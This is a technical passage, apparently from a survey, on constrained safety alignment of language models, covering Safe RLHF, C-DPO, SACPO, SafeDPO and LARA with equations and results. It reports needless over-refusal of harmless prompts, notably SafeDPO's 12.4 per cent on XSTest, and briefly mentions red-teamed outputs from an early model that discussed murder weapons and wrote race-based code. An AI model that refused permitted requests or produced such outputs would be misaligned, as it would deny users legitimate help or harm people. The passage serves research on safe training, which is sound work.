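Dividing by 1 + λ gives the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), so the weights always add up to 1. At λ = 1 they are equal, and at λ = 9 the cost has 90 per cent of the weight. Increasing λ therefore changes the direction of the update without making it much larger.

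The division would also weaken the KL penalty if the whole penalty sat in the reward. Its strength would be β/(1 + λ), so at λ = 9 only a tenth would remain, just when training was pushing hardest against harm. Dai and colleagues avoid this by subtracting half the penalty from the reward and adding the other half to the cost. Writing k for the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy, the combined score is

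$$\frac{\bigl(R-\tfrac{\beta}{2}k\bigr)-\lambda\bigl(C+\tfrac{\beta}{2}k\bigr)}{1+\lambda}=\frac{R-\lambda C}{1+\lambda}-\frac{\beta}{2}\,k$$

Safe RLHF uses a β of 0.1, so the penalty has a strength of 0.05 whatever the value of λ. But the penalty grows relative to the reward as λ grows, because the reward's weight shrinks. Multiplying the right-hand side by 1 + λ gives the penalty a weight of β(1 + λ)/2, which equals β only when λ = 1. Safe RLHF therefore solves a slightly different problem from the standard one with a fixed β.

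Another term in the update trains the policy on ordinary examples of instructions and answers so that it keeps its general abilities. This term is outside the division, so λ does not affect its weight.

### Updating the multiplier

Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of λ:

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar{C}+d)$$

Here C̄ is the moving average of the cost model's outputs, α is the step size and −d is the safety limit. In the later rounds, d was 3 and α was 0.04. Suppose λ is 1 and the average cost is −1, which is 2 above the limit of −3. Then ln λ rises by 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08, and λ becomes e^0.08, about 1.083. If the average cost is instead −5, ln λ falls by 0.08 and λ drops to about 0.923.

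The extra factor of λ appears because the program follows the slope of the penalty λ(C̄ + d) with respect to ln λ. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero without a cut-off, but it also makes the speed of adjustment depend on λ. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, gives the usual additive rule, which would add 0.08 to λ at every step in this example. Under the logarithmic rule, with the average cost stuck at −1, λ rises from 1 past 2 in seven updates but takes about 63 to go from 0.1 to 0.2, while a λ of 5 rises to about 7.5 in a single update. A multiplier that has fallen during a safe period therefore rises slowly when harm returns.

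The moving average smooths out chance differences between batches but adds some delay. According to OmniSafe, a large initial λ or a large step size can leave the policy with little reward, while small values can let it exceed the limit.

### Three rounds with Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, an early chat model made by training LLaMA-7B on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. They chose it partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompts, which were useful to compare. Three rounds produced the models Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3.

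Before the second and third rounds, the researchers attacked the latest model themselves and added successful attacks to the prompts, a practice called red-teaming. Asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 refused, then went on to discuss which weapons would suit. It also wrote a Python program that judged government officials by race. Beaver-v3 refused both requests. Other settings changed between rounds as well:

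| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference policy | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 |
| New red-team prompts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on instruction examples | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Labellers judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, against 2.45 per cent of Beaver-v3's. In human comparisons, Beaver-v3's Elo score was 363.86 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 237.98 points higher for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gain was 244.91 points for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness, so harmlessness improved more than helpfulness, the reverse of the human result.

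These are large gains from a weak starting point, but the test was close to the training material. Dai and colleagues built the evaluation set from prompts written for their 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets that they had kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. The results are therefore weaker evidence about kinds of attack the team had not thought of.

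The results also don't show how much the multiplier contributed. Each round brought new prompts, new human judgements and newly trained reward and cost models. The reference policy changed too, so the KL penalty let each model move further from Alpaca-7B than a single round would have. The team did not run three rounds with a fixed weight, or three rounds of ordinary RLHF with the same red-teaming, so some of the improvement might have occurred without an adjustable λ.

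### Adjustable and fixed weights compared

The most direct test of the multiplier replaced it with a fixed weight ν, so that the policy maximised R − νC. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100), and 1 and 2 gave the most balanced models. In GPT-4's comparisons with Alpaca-7B, even these two models improved less than the Safe RLHF model.

This is good evidence that a badly chosen weight produces a worse policy, and that an adjustable weight can save developers from searching for a good one. It is weaker evidence that adjustment finds policies that no fixed weight could. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final λ should do as well, and that value may have fallen between the ones tested, for example between 0.5 and 1. Alternatively, training that starts with a high λ, while the model is still harmful, and ends with a low one may reach a better policy in a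 limited number of steps. The difference could also be due to chance variation between runs. A run with the weight fixed at the final λ would help to separate these explanations, but Dai and colleagues do not report one. They also do not state in which of the three rounds they made the comparison.

### Images and text

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that read both images and text, because an image can make a harmless-looking question dangerous. In the paper's tests, one such model, Qwen2-VL-7B, gave unsafe answers to 3.6 per cent of a set of questions without their images and 27.6 per cent with them.

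The BeaverTails-V dataset has about 32,000 prompts in 20 categories of harm. The images came from a search engine and were filtered by hand, and a language model wrote eight questions for each. Plain safety labels were inconsistent because annotators looked at different parts of an image. The dataset therefore also includes labels for minor, moderate or severe harm. Each answer's safety is rated on a seven-point scale, on which a bare refusal scores 0, below a refusal that explains the danger.

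Harm was harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 training comparisons, the reward model ranked 82.2 per cent of test pairs correctly, but the cost model ranked only 54.5 per cent correctly, barely better than guessing. With 30,000 comparisons, the reward model reached 86.3 per cent and the cost model 80.4 per cent.

The main change to the algorithm is a ceiling on λ. Ji and colleagues found that the model could collapse without one, so they added an upper bound to the usual additive rule, although the paper's appendix repeats Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule. In the training run they describe, λ quickly reached the ceiling, stayed there while unsafe answers became rarer, then fluctuated with the cost and finally fell to zero. While λ is at the ceiling, training is the same as with a fixed weight. If a task needed a larger multiplier than the ceiling allows, the policy could keep exceeding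 the cost limit.

The team trained three models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge each against its starting version on five sets of test questions. The win rates below are averages over the five sets, and 0.5 means no change.

| Starting model | Safety, BeaverTails-V | Safety, average | Helpfulness, BeaverTails-V | Helpfulness, average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.579 | 0.676 | 0.770 | 0.753 |
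| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.689 | 0.707 | 0.720 | 0.729 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.580 | 0.667 | 0.630 | 0.671 |

All three models improved in both safety and helpfulness on every set. The abstract gives gains of 34.2 and 34.3 per cent respectively. These appear to be relative figures, since a rise from 0.5 to about 0.67 is 34 per cent but only 17 percentage points.

Training for safety alone improved safety more than Safe RLHF-V did. A version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained directly on the safety comparisons, without a reward or cost model, had an average safety win rate of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for Safe RLHF-V. The advantage of the constrained method is that it improves both helpfulness and safety. It is also uncertain how well the gains reflect human opinion, because GPT-4o, which Ji and colleagues defend as a substitute for human annotators in building the dataset, also judged the results.

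Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison with fixed weights on Qwen2-VL-7B, this time varying the starting value of λ. When λ was fixed, the win rates varied sharply with its value, and the model produced gibberish at the extremes. Both win rates stayed near 70 per cent for every starting value they tried when λ could change during training. This supports the practical benefit more clearly than the earlier experiment did, though the developer still has to choose the step size, the ceiling and the limit.

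### Use after 2023

Safe RLHF spread among researchers partly because its materials are public. The project's web page, PKU-Alignment's *Constrained Value-Aligned LLM via Safe RLHF*, offers the code, trained reward and cost models, and a dataset of up to a million labelled pairs, so researchers can skip the most expensive steps. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, uses the released models to train Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters. The reward and cost models are each about 100 times larger than Pythia-70m.

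Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its cost limit. To address this, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the separate reward and cost models but adds a statistical test. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text.

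Documented use by companies and public developers is much harder to find. OpenAI addressed the same conflict between helpfulness and harm when training GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that credits helpfulness and penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity. This is closer to a fixed trade-off in the reward, and the paper's conclusion mentions neither a limit on average harm nor a multiplier.

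*HKGAI-V1* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Hong Kong model with 685 billion parameters, built on DeepSeek's architecture and trained to follow local laws and values. Sirui Han and Yike Guo worked on both this project and Safe RLHF-V, and the report cites Safe RLHF as related work. But its stated training objective is ordinary RLHF, with a single reward and a KL penalty of fixed strength.

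### Memory, money and inherited errors

The size of the training system is a likely obstacle to wider use. Ordinary PPO training for a language model needs four networks: the policy, the reference policy, a reward model and a critic. Safe RLHF adds a cost model and a second critic. If each network has seven billion parameters stored at two bytes per parameter, the six take up about 84 gigabytes. The policy and the two critics need further memory for gradients and optimiser states. Reinforcement learning is also slow, because the policy has to generate new answers for every update.

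Collecting human judgements adds to the expense, since each round needs new comparisons and labels. Dai and colleagues paid their labellers an estimated 7 to 9 US dollars an hour, above the local average, and list the financial cost among the limitations of their work.

Errors in the two scoring models are a more serious problem, because the policy learns from their scores. The reward model ranked 76 to 78 per cent of test pairs correctly in each round. Training can make such errors worse by pushing the policy towards answers that a model overrates. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) shows this with PPO and no KL penalty. As training raised the learned reward, the score from a separate "gold" model, which stood in for people's true preferences, rose at first and then fell.

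If the policy produces harmful answers that the cost model rates as safe, training reinforces them and lowers λ. The error goes uncorrected until the next round, when new labels can fix it.

A cost model that rates safe answers as unsafe makes the trained model needlessly cautious. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words more than to meaning. One of their test answers told a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith. The cost model scored this answer 0.80, and any score above zero means unsafe. The researchers also collected the Safe RLHF model's answers to 1,000 prompts. Human experts confirmed at least 714 of them as safe, but the cost model rated only 94 as safe, and eight of those were actually unsafe. With a cost model like that,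 λ would keep rising even though most answers were harmless.

This is far from the accuracy of about 85 per cent that Dai and colleagues measured in their later rounds. Many prompts in the newer test contain sensitive words or attempts to trick the model, so they may have been unlike the cost model's training data. The cost model's zero point could also have shifted on unfamiliar prompts, which would make nearly every answer look unsafe even if it ranked the answers correctly.

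Pandit and colleagues argue that comparisons can outweigh safety labels and push a safe answer's cost above zero, because five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. However, the loss that Dai and colleagues use adds two label terms for every comparison, so the comparisons do not outnumber the labels there. The human test is the stronger part of the criticism.

Their alternative, CS-RLHF, trains the cost model on 2,500 labelled answers without any comparisons. It also replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

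$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\;J_C(\pi)-b\bigr)$$

This penalty stops pushing the cost down once the policy meets the limit, whereas an ordinary fixed weight keeps pushing. The researchers prove that a large enough λ keeps the excess cost of the best policy below any chosen tolerance. The required λ grows as the tolerance shrinks. In practice, they tried several values and picked a moderate one, which brings back part of the search that an adjustable multiplier was meant to avoid.

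In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, CS-RLHF's answers had a win rate against Safe RLHF's of about 54 per cent for helpfulness and 59 per cent for harmlessness, counting a tie as half a win. On 120 prompts designed to get round the safety training, 106 of CS-RLHF's answers were classified as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's, but the test used CS-RLHF's own cost model to classify them. Because Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the penalty, these comparisons do not show whether the fixed penalty is better than an adjustable λ.

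## Solving for the multiplier when the best policy is known in closed form

Safe RLHF updates λ while the policy trains, and each update depends on answers the model has just written. With the KL penalty used for language models, however, the best policy for any fixed λ has a closed-form formula. Finding the right λ then becomes a search over a single number, which can be finished before the compute-intensive training starts.

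### The best policy for a fixed multiplier

With λ fixed, the Lagrangian averages the reward, minus the weighted cost and the KL charge, over prompts and over the policy's responses:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\lambda b$$

The derivation in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* compares the policy with a reweighted copy of the reference policy. To build the copy, multiply each response's reference probability by exp((r − λc)/β), then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

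$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}}{Z_\lambda(x)},\qquad Z_\lambda(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\right]$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the combined score in terms of the new policy:

$$r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_\lambda(x)$$

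Putting this into the Lagrangian makes the reference policy cancel, which leaves

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\log Z_\lambda(x)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)\bigr]+\lambda b$$

The policy π now appears only in the middle term. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π_λ is the only policy that maximizes L.

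A smaller β makes the formula favour high-scoring responses more strongly. When β is 1, a one-point lead in combined score multiplies the ratio of one response's probability to another's by e, about 2.7. When β is 0.1, as in Safe RLHF, it multiplies that ratio by about 22,000. A response that the reference policy never gives still has zero probability after reweighting. Computing Z exactly is infeasible for a language model because Z sums over every possible response, so the methods below estimate it from samples or make it cancel out.

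### The dual function, its slope and its curvature

When π = π_λ the KL term vanishes, and what remains is the dual function:

$$g(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\log Z_\lambda(x)\bigr]+\lambda b$$

Differentiating log Z brings down a factor of −c/β and averages it with exactly the weights that define π_λ. The β in front cancels, so the slope is the limit minus the expected cost of the best policy for that λ:

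$$g'(\lambda)=b-\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\lambda}\bigl[c(x,y)\bigr]$$

If the expected cost of the best policy for the current λ exceeds the limit, the slope of g is negative, so increasing λ lowers g. Gradient descent on g is therefore the usual multiplier update from the first section, except that it uses this policy's expected cost instead of that of a partly trained policy.

Differentiating again gives the curvature, because raising λ slightly shifts probability away from responses with above-average cost:

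$$g''(\lambda)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda}\bigl(c(x,y)\bigr)\bigr]$$

A variance is never negative, so g is convex and the expected cost falls or stays level as λ rises. Chittepu and colleagues use this to find λ by binary search. They try a value, check whether the expected cost is above or below the limit, and halve the range. The variance in the formula measures how much cost varies among responses to the same prompt. If all responses to each prompt had the same cost, λ would not affect the policy, however much costs differed between prompts.

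At the lowest point of g, either the expected cost equals the limit, or λ is 0 because the best policy for the reward alone is already within the limit. Chittepu and colleagues describe this λ as a shadow price for harm. In economics, a shadow price is the value of relaxing a constraint by one unit.

### Two responses worked out in full

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference policy gives each half the time. The first has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. The second has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. Let β be 1, and suppose the expected cost must be at most −0.5. The reference policy has an expected cost of 0, so it exceeds the limit.

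The combined scores are 2 − λ and λ, which differ by 2 − 2λ. The two responses start out equally likely, so the best policy gives the first one with probability

$$p(\lambda)=\frac{e^{2-\lambda}}{e^{2-\lambda}+e^{\lambda}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2-2\lambda)}}$$

Its expected cost is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Starting from λ = 0 with a step size of 1, each update adds the expected cost plus 0.5 to λ:

| λ | Probability of first response | Expected cost | Excess over limit |
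|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.762 | 1.262 |
| 1.262 | 0.372 | −0.256 | 0.244 |
| 1.506 | 0.267 | −0.467 | 0.033 |
| 1.539 | 0.254 | −0.492 | 0.008 |

At the exact value of λ, the expected cost equals its limit of −0.5. This requires p = 0.25, so the odds of the first response are 1 to 3. The log-odds, 2 − 2λ, must then equal −ln 3, which gives λ = 1 + (ln 3)/2, or about 1.549.

The curvature determines how quickly the updates converge. At the solution it equals the variance of the cost, 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so each unit step near the solution removes about three quarters of the remaining error. The error is 0.043 after the second update and 0.010 after the third.

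The step size of 1 was also a safe choice. Latham and Moharrami show that the curvature is at most the squared range of the costs, averaged over prompts and divided by 4β. Here the range is 2 and β is 1, so the bound is 1. Their algorithm uses the reciprocal of such a bound as its step size, which lets λ approach the answer from below without overshooting. If β were 0.1, the same rule would give a step size of 0.1.

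The dual function g can also confirm that solving for λ gives the same optimal value as solving the constrained problem directly. At λ = 1.549, g is 0.369. The policy at that λ has an expected reward of 0.5 and a KL penalty of 0.131, so its net value is also 0.369. At λ = 0, g is 1.434, the value of the best policy without the limit. The limit therefore lowers the best achievable value by 1.065, and relaxing it by 0.01 would raise that value by about 0.015.

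### When the dual problem gives the right answer

The agreement between those two values is strong duality: the lowest value of the dual function equals the highest value of the original problem. For language models, it rests on two properties of the problem. The objective is concave in the response probabilities, because expected reward is linear in them and the KL charge is convex, and the expected cost is linear. What remains is Slater's condition, which requires some policy to meet the limit with room to spare:

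$$J_C(\tilde\pi)\le b-\rho\qquad\text{for some policy }\tilde\pi\text{ and some }\rho>0$$

The C-DPO paper, *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, prints this condition with the wrong sign. As printed, the condition requires only that some policy exceed the limit by no more than a positive amount, so a policy that breaks the limit could satisfy it. The proof requires the version above.

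The condition is usually easy to meet in practice. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, point out that it is easy to obtain a policy that refuses anything potentially unsafe if usefulness doesn't matter. When there is a finite list of candidate responses, Latham and Moharrami pick the one with the best constraint score for each prompt and check how much slack this leaves in the constraint after allowing for estimation error.

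The amount of room also caps the multiplier. Let λ* be the minimiser of g, let π* be the best policy within the limit, and let J_R include the KL charge. Since g(λ*) is the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies, it is at least the value for the Slater policy π̃:

$$J_R(\pi^*)=g(\lambda^*)\;\ge\;L(\tilde\pi,\lambda^*)\;\ge\;J_R(\tilde\pi)+\lambda^*\rho$$

Rearranging gives

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{J_R(\pi^*)-J_R(\tilde\pi)}{\rho}\le\frac{g(0)-J_R(\tilde\pi)}{\rho}$$

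Wachi and colleagues state the first bound. The second is looser, but it doesn't require knowing the best constrained policy in advance, so Latham and Moharrami can use it to set their search range. In the example, always giving the second response has a cost of −1, which is 0.5 below the limit. Its reward is 0 and its KL penalty is ln 2, or 0.693. The bounds are 2.12 and 4.25, and the true λ* is 1.549.

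λ* can grow without bound as the room shrinks. Tightening the limit in the example to −0.9 raises λ* to 2.47, and tightening it to −0.99 raises it to 3.65. At −1, only the policy that always gives the second response meets the limit, and it does so exactly. No finite λ produces that policy, because the reweighted probability of the first response never reaches zero. A multiplier that keeps climbing during such a search may therefore mean that the limit is as strict as the reference policy's responses allow, or stricter.

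### C-DPO: relabelling the pairs after every change in λ

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the closed form to train a policy without reinforcement learning. With λ = 0, the formula expresses a response's reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A comparison involves two responses to the same prompt, so that term cancels. The Bradley-Terry likelihood then depends only on the policy, and training minimises

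$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one.

This can't solve the constrained problem as it stands, because people compared responses on usefulness or on safety, not on r − λc. C-DPO creates the missing comparisons with a reward model and a cost model. It computes r − λc for both responses in each stored pair and draws a new preference from the Bradley-Terry model. In the example, people judging usefulness would prefer the first response 88 per cent of the time, but relabelling at λ = 1.549 marks it as preferred only 25 per cent of the time.

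One cycle of C-DPO relabels the pairs, runs DPO on them, measures the cost of the resulting model and updates λ. After a set number of cycles, the program returns the model with the highest reward among those within the limit. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 15,000 entries from BeaverTails using a single graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. They scored five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts, with a limit of 0 on the average cost:

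| Model | Reward | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 1.78 ± 7.07 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
| DPO without a constraint | 6.16 ± 6.15 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 ± 6.01 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 ± 5.79 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 ± 5.59 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |

The two C-DPO rows use fixed values of λ, so they show the trade-off between reward and cost more clearly than they show the automatic search for λ. As the theory predicts, the smaller multiplier gave a higher reward and a cost closer to the limit.

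The comparison with Safe RLHF is harder to interpret. Beaver-v1's cost was more than 11 points below the limit, so it had given up reward for safety that the limit didn't require. It also started from Alpaca-7B, an earlier model than Llama 2. At λ = 0.4, the average cost was within the limit, but if the figures after ± are standard deviations and the costs are roughly normally distributed, nearly half of the responses had a positive cost.

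Huang and colleagues criticize the procedure because each change in λ requires another full round of DPO, and because the printed update does not stop λ from falling below zero. λ could become negative when a model is well within the limit, and a negative λ would reward harmful responses.

### Finding λ before any training

The formula for g averages over the reference policy's responses and doesn't involve a trained policy. *One-Shot Safety Alignment*, by Huang and colleagues, uses this fact to find λ from stored scores, and then trains the language model once.

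MoCAN, the version for developers who have reward and cost models, generates a batch of responses with the reference model and scores them with the other two. To estimate the expected cost at a given λ, it weights each stored response by exp((r − λc)/β), rescales the weights for each prompt to add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the costs. Trying another λ only requires recalculating the weights. Once λ has converged, MoCAN relabels pairs by the combined score r − λc, as C-DPO does, and runs DPO on them.

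The 2024 experiments used Alpaca-7B, with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Huang and colleagues set eight targets for the improvement in the average safety score over the reference model, from −1.4 to 5.4, and trained a model for each resulting λ. The calculation predicted the trained models' improvements well, and the models nearly met their targets. This is good evidence that DPO can approximate the closed-form policy. It is weaker evidence about real safety, because the experiment treated the Safe RLHF reward and cost models as the truth both in choosing λ and in checking the targets.

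The number of responses per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. The estimate of λ stabilised with about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict safety limits. This is probably because meeting a strict limit depends on rare, very safe responses. If the reference model gives such a response once in 200 attempts, a sample of 128 misses it 53 per cent of the time, and λ has to rise to meet the limit with the remaining responses.

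A second version, PeCAN, works without separate reward and cost models. It first uses DPO to train one language model on usefulness comparisons and another on safety comparisons. Each model then scores an answer by the logarithm of its probability relative to the reference model, which gives the score up to an unknown shift for each prompt. This shift would make an absolute limit meaningless, but it cancels in the relative limit described earlier. With one safety criterion, PeCAN needs three DPO runs instead of one. It did slightly worse than MoCAN when GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to inaccurate scores from the first two models.

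Latham and Moharrami tested the same kind of search on about 74,000 pairs of stored responses, but they maximized safety while requiring a minimum level of helpfulness. Their policy could choose only between the two responses in each pair, as in the worked example, so the closed form was exact and they didn't need to train a language model. The shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.2394 to 0.0006 on the training pairs and was zero on 7,000 test pairs. These results show that the search works, but they are based on learned scores, so people might still disagree with the choices.

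The experiment also shows why a tight bound on the curvature is useful. The largest parameter norm was about 116 and β was 0.3, so a cruder bound, the square of that norm divided by β, allows a step of only about 0.00002. The researchers used a larger step that adapts to the distance from the limit. Their convergence proof does not cover this adaptive step.

### SACPO: one criterion after the other

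An exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the reweighting can take place in two stages:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\underbrace{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}_{\text{policy trained for reward}}\;e^{-\lambda c(x,y)/\beta}$$

The first two factors give the best policy for reward alone. Training that policy for safety, with the policy itself as the new reference and a KL strength of β/λ, therefore gives the same policy as training for reward and safety together. In the example, reward training raises the odds of the first response from 1 to e², or 7.39. Safety training at λ = 1.549 then multiplies those odds by e^(−3.099), or 0.045, which brings them to 1/3, as before.

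Wachi and colleagues' SACPO method uses this idea. Each stage can use its own dataset and algorithm, and neither needs a separate reward or cost model. A developer can also start from a public model already trained to be helpful. The argument depends on the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues extend the search for λ to other measures of distance from the reference policy, but with those measures the two stages no longer multiply together.

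Wachi and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on the Safe RLHF preference data. They had GPT-4 compare the resulting models with the original, judging helpfulness on 129 ordinary requests and safety on 83 red-team prompts. They kept the prompt sets separate because in early experiments GPT-4 had rated some very safe models as more helpful than the researchers did. SACPO with DPO in both stages beat Safe RLHF on both criteria. Replacing DPO in the helpfulness stage with KTO, an algorithm that learns from single responses marked good or bad, also worked well. Using KTO in the safety stage worked much worse, and they give no firm explanation.

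In theory the order of the stages makes no difference. This mostly held in experiments, but training for safety first and then very strongly for helpfulness gave noticeably different results. A real network only approximates the best policy at each stage, so errors from the first stage carry over into the second.

SACPO doesn't specify how to find λ. Wachi and colleagues tried many values of β/λ rather than updating λ during training, because judgments of a language model's outputs are noisy. Their variant P-SACPO, which takes less compute, trains one model with a deliberately large λ and averages its network weights with those of the reward-trained model. Averaging the two models' log-probabilities would give the exact policy for an intermediate λ. In the example, averaging them equally for λ = 0 and λ = 3.1 gives the policy for λ = 1.55. Averaging network weights only approximates this,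 but it gave good trade-offs in the tests. With either variant, someone still has to measure each candidate's cost to know whether it meets the limit. *BSO* also counts the several training stages as a drawback.

### SafeDPO: no multiplier

All the methods so far limit the average cost. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the hard constraint, under which no response may be unsafe. It gives every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity, so the closed-form solution gives those responses zero probability. The best policy keeps only the safe responses and reweights them by exp(r/β). The method requires the reference policy to give safe responses to every prompt with at least some minimum probability. In the example, the best policy would always give the second response, as if λ were infinite.

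SafeDPO has no multiplier to solve for, and its training data needs only usefulness comparisons and safety labels. It keeps a pair if the preferred response is safe, swaps the preference if only the other response is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. Ordinary DPO on the edited pairs then targets the hard-constrained policy.

An optional margin Δ pushes safe and unsafe responses further apart. It changes the loss for pairs with one of each:

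$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{unsafe}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{unsafe}}\mid x)}-\Delta\right)$$

At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero, and a margin of 2 raises the gradient's strength from 0.50 to 0.88. *BSO* calls the margin a heuristic, and Kim and colleagues prove that it leaves the best policy unchanged; both are correct. The loss on a mixed pair keeps falling as the gap widens, so its optimum is at an infinite gap, and shifting the gap by the margin Δ does not change that optimum. The margin does affect how far a real training run gets, and a margin of 50 reduced helpfulness.

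After training on about 27,000 entries from the Safe RLHF data, SafeDPO gave harmless responses to about 97 per cent of test prompts, according to a cost model. The rate was between 95 and 98 per cent for models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Removing the pairs with an unsafe winner, without swapping any, gave a much lower rate. The ideal policy gives unsafe responses zero probability, but a trained network only approximates that policy and can still produce them.

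Kim and colleagues also asked whether the models refuse too much. XSTest, a public benchmark, has 250 harmless prompts, some of which sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game, and 200 unsafe ones. GPT-5.1 judged the answers:

| Method | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| SafeDPO | 100 | 12.4 |
| SACPO | 86 | 2.4 |
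| Safe RLHF | 84.5 | 3.2 |
| P-SACPO | 84.5 | 1.2 |
| DPO for harmlessness | 81.5 | 4 |
| DPO for helpfulness | 14.5 | 0 |

SafeDPO fully or partly refused 31 of the 250 harmless prompts, while Safe RLHF refused eight. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the hard constraint, which allows no unsafe responses and so pushes the policy to avoid borderline questions. A limit on average cost lets the developer trade some of that caution for usefulness, but SafeDPO has no equivalent setting.

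Five human annotators rated SafeDPO and Safe RLHF almost equally, with safety scores of 0.943 and 0.932 and helpfulness scores of 0.499 and 0.497. Both were safer but less helpful than the starting model, which scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness. Automatic evaluation had suggested that SafeDPO also improved helpfulness. The annotators judged helpfulness by different criteria from those behind the training data, so the size of the drop in helpfulness is uncertain.

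### LARA: applying the trade-off while the model answers

LARA, from Chittepu and colleagues, uses the dual function without retraining the language model. It needs a reward model r and a cost model c. The reference model answers a small set of calibration prompts, and a binary search finds λ from the answers' reward and cost scores. The combined score r − λc can then steer any decoding method that accepts a score. The simplest is best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. A new safety limit requires only another search, but best-of-N sampling takes N times as much computation per answer.

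Chittepu and colleagues overstate how well λ fits best-of-N sampling when they present it as exact. The closed-form policy depends on β, whereas best-of-N depends on N. In the two-response example at λ = 1.549, best-of-2 returns the first response only when it is sampled both times. This happens a quarter of the time, which happens to meet the limit exactly. Best-of-4 returns the first response one time in 16, which lowers the average cost to −0.875, further than the limit requires, and gives up reward unnecessarily. N therefore has to be chosen to suit β.

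The match was close in the experiments. For a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave λ = 0.6. Smaller values broke the cost limit, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. The pattern was the same for Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

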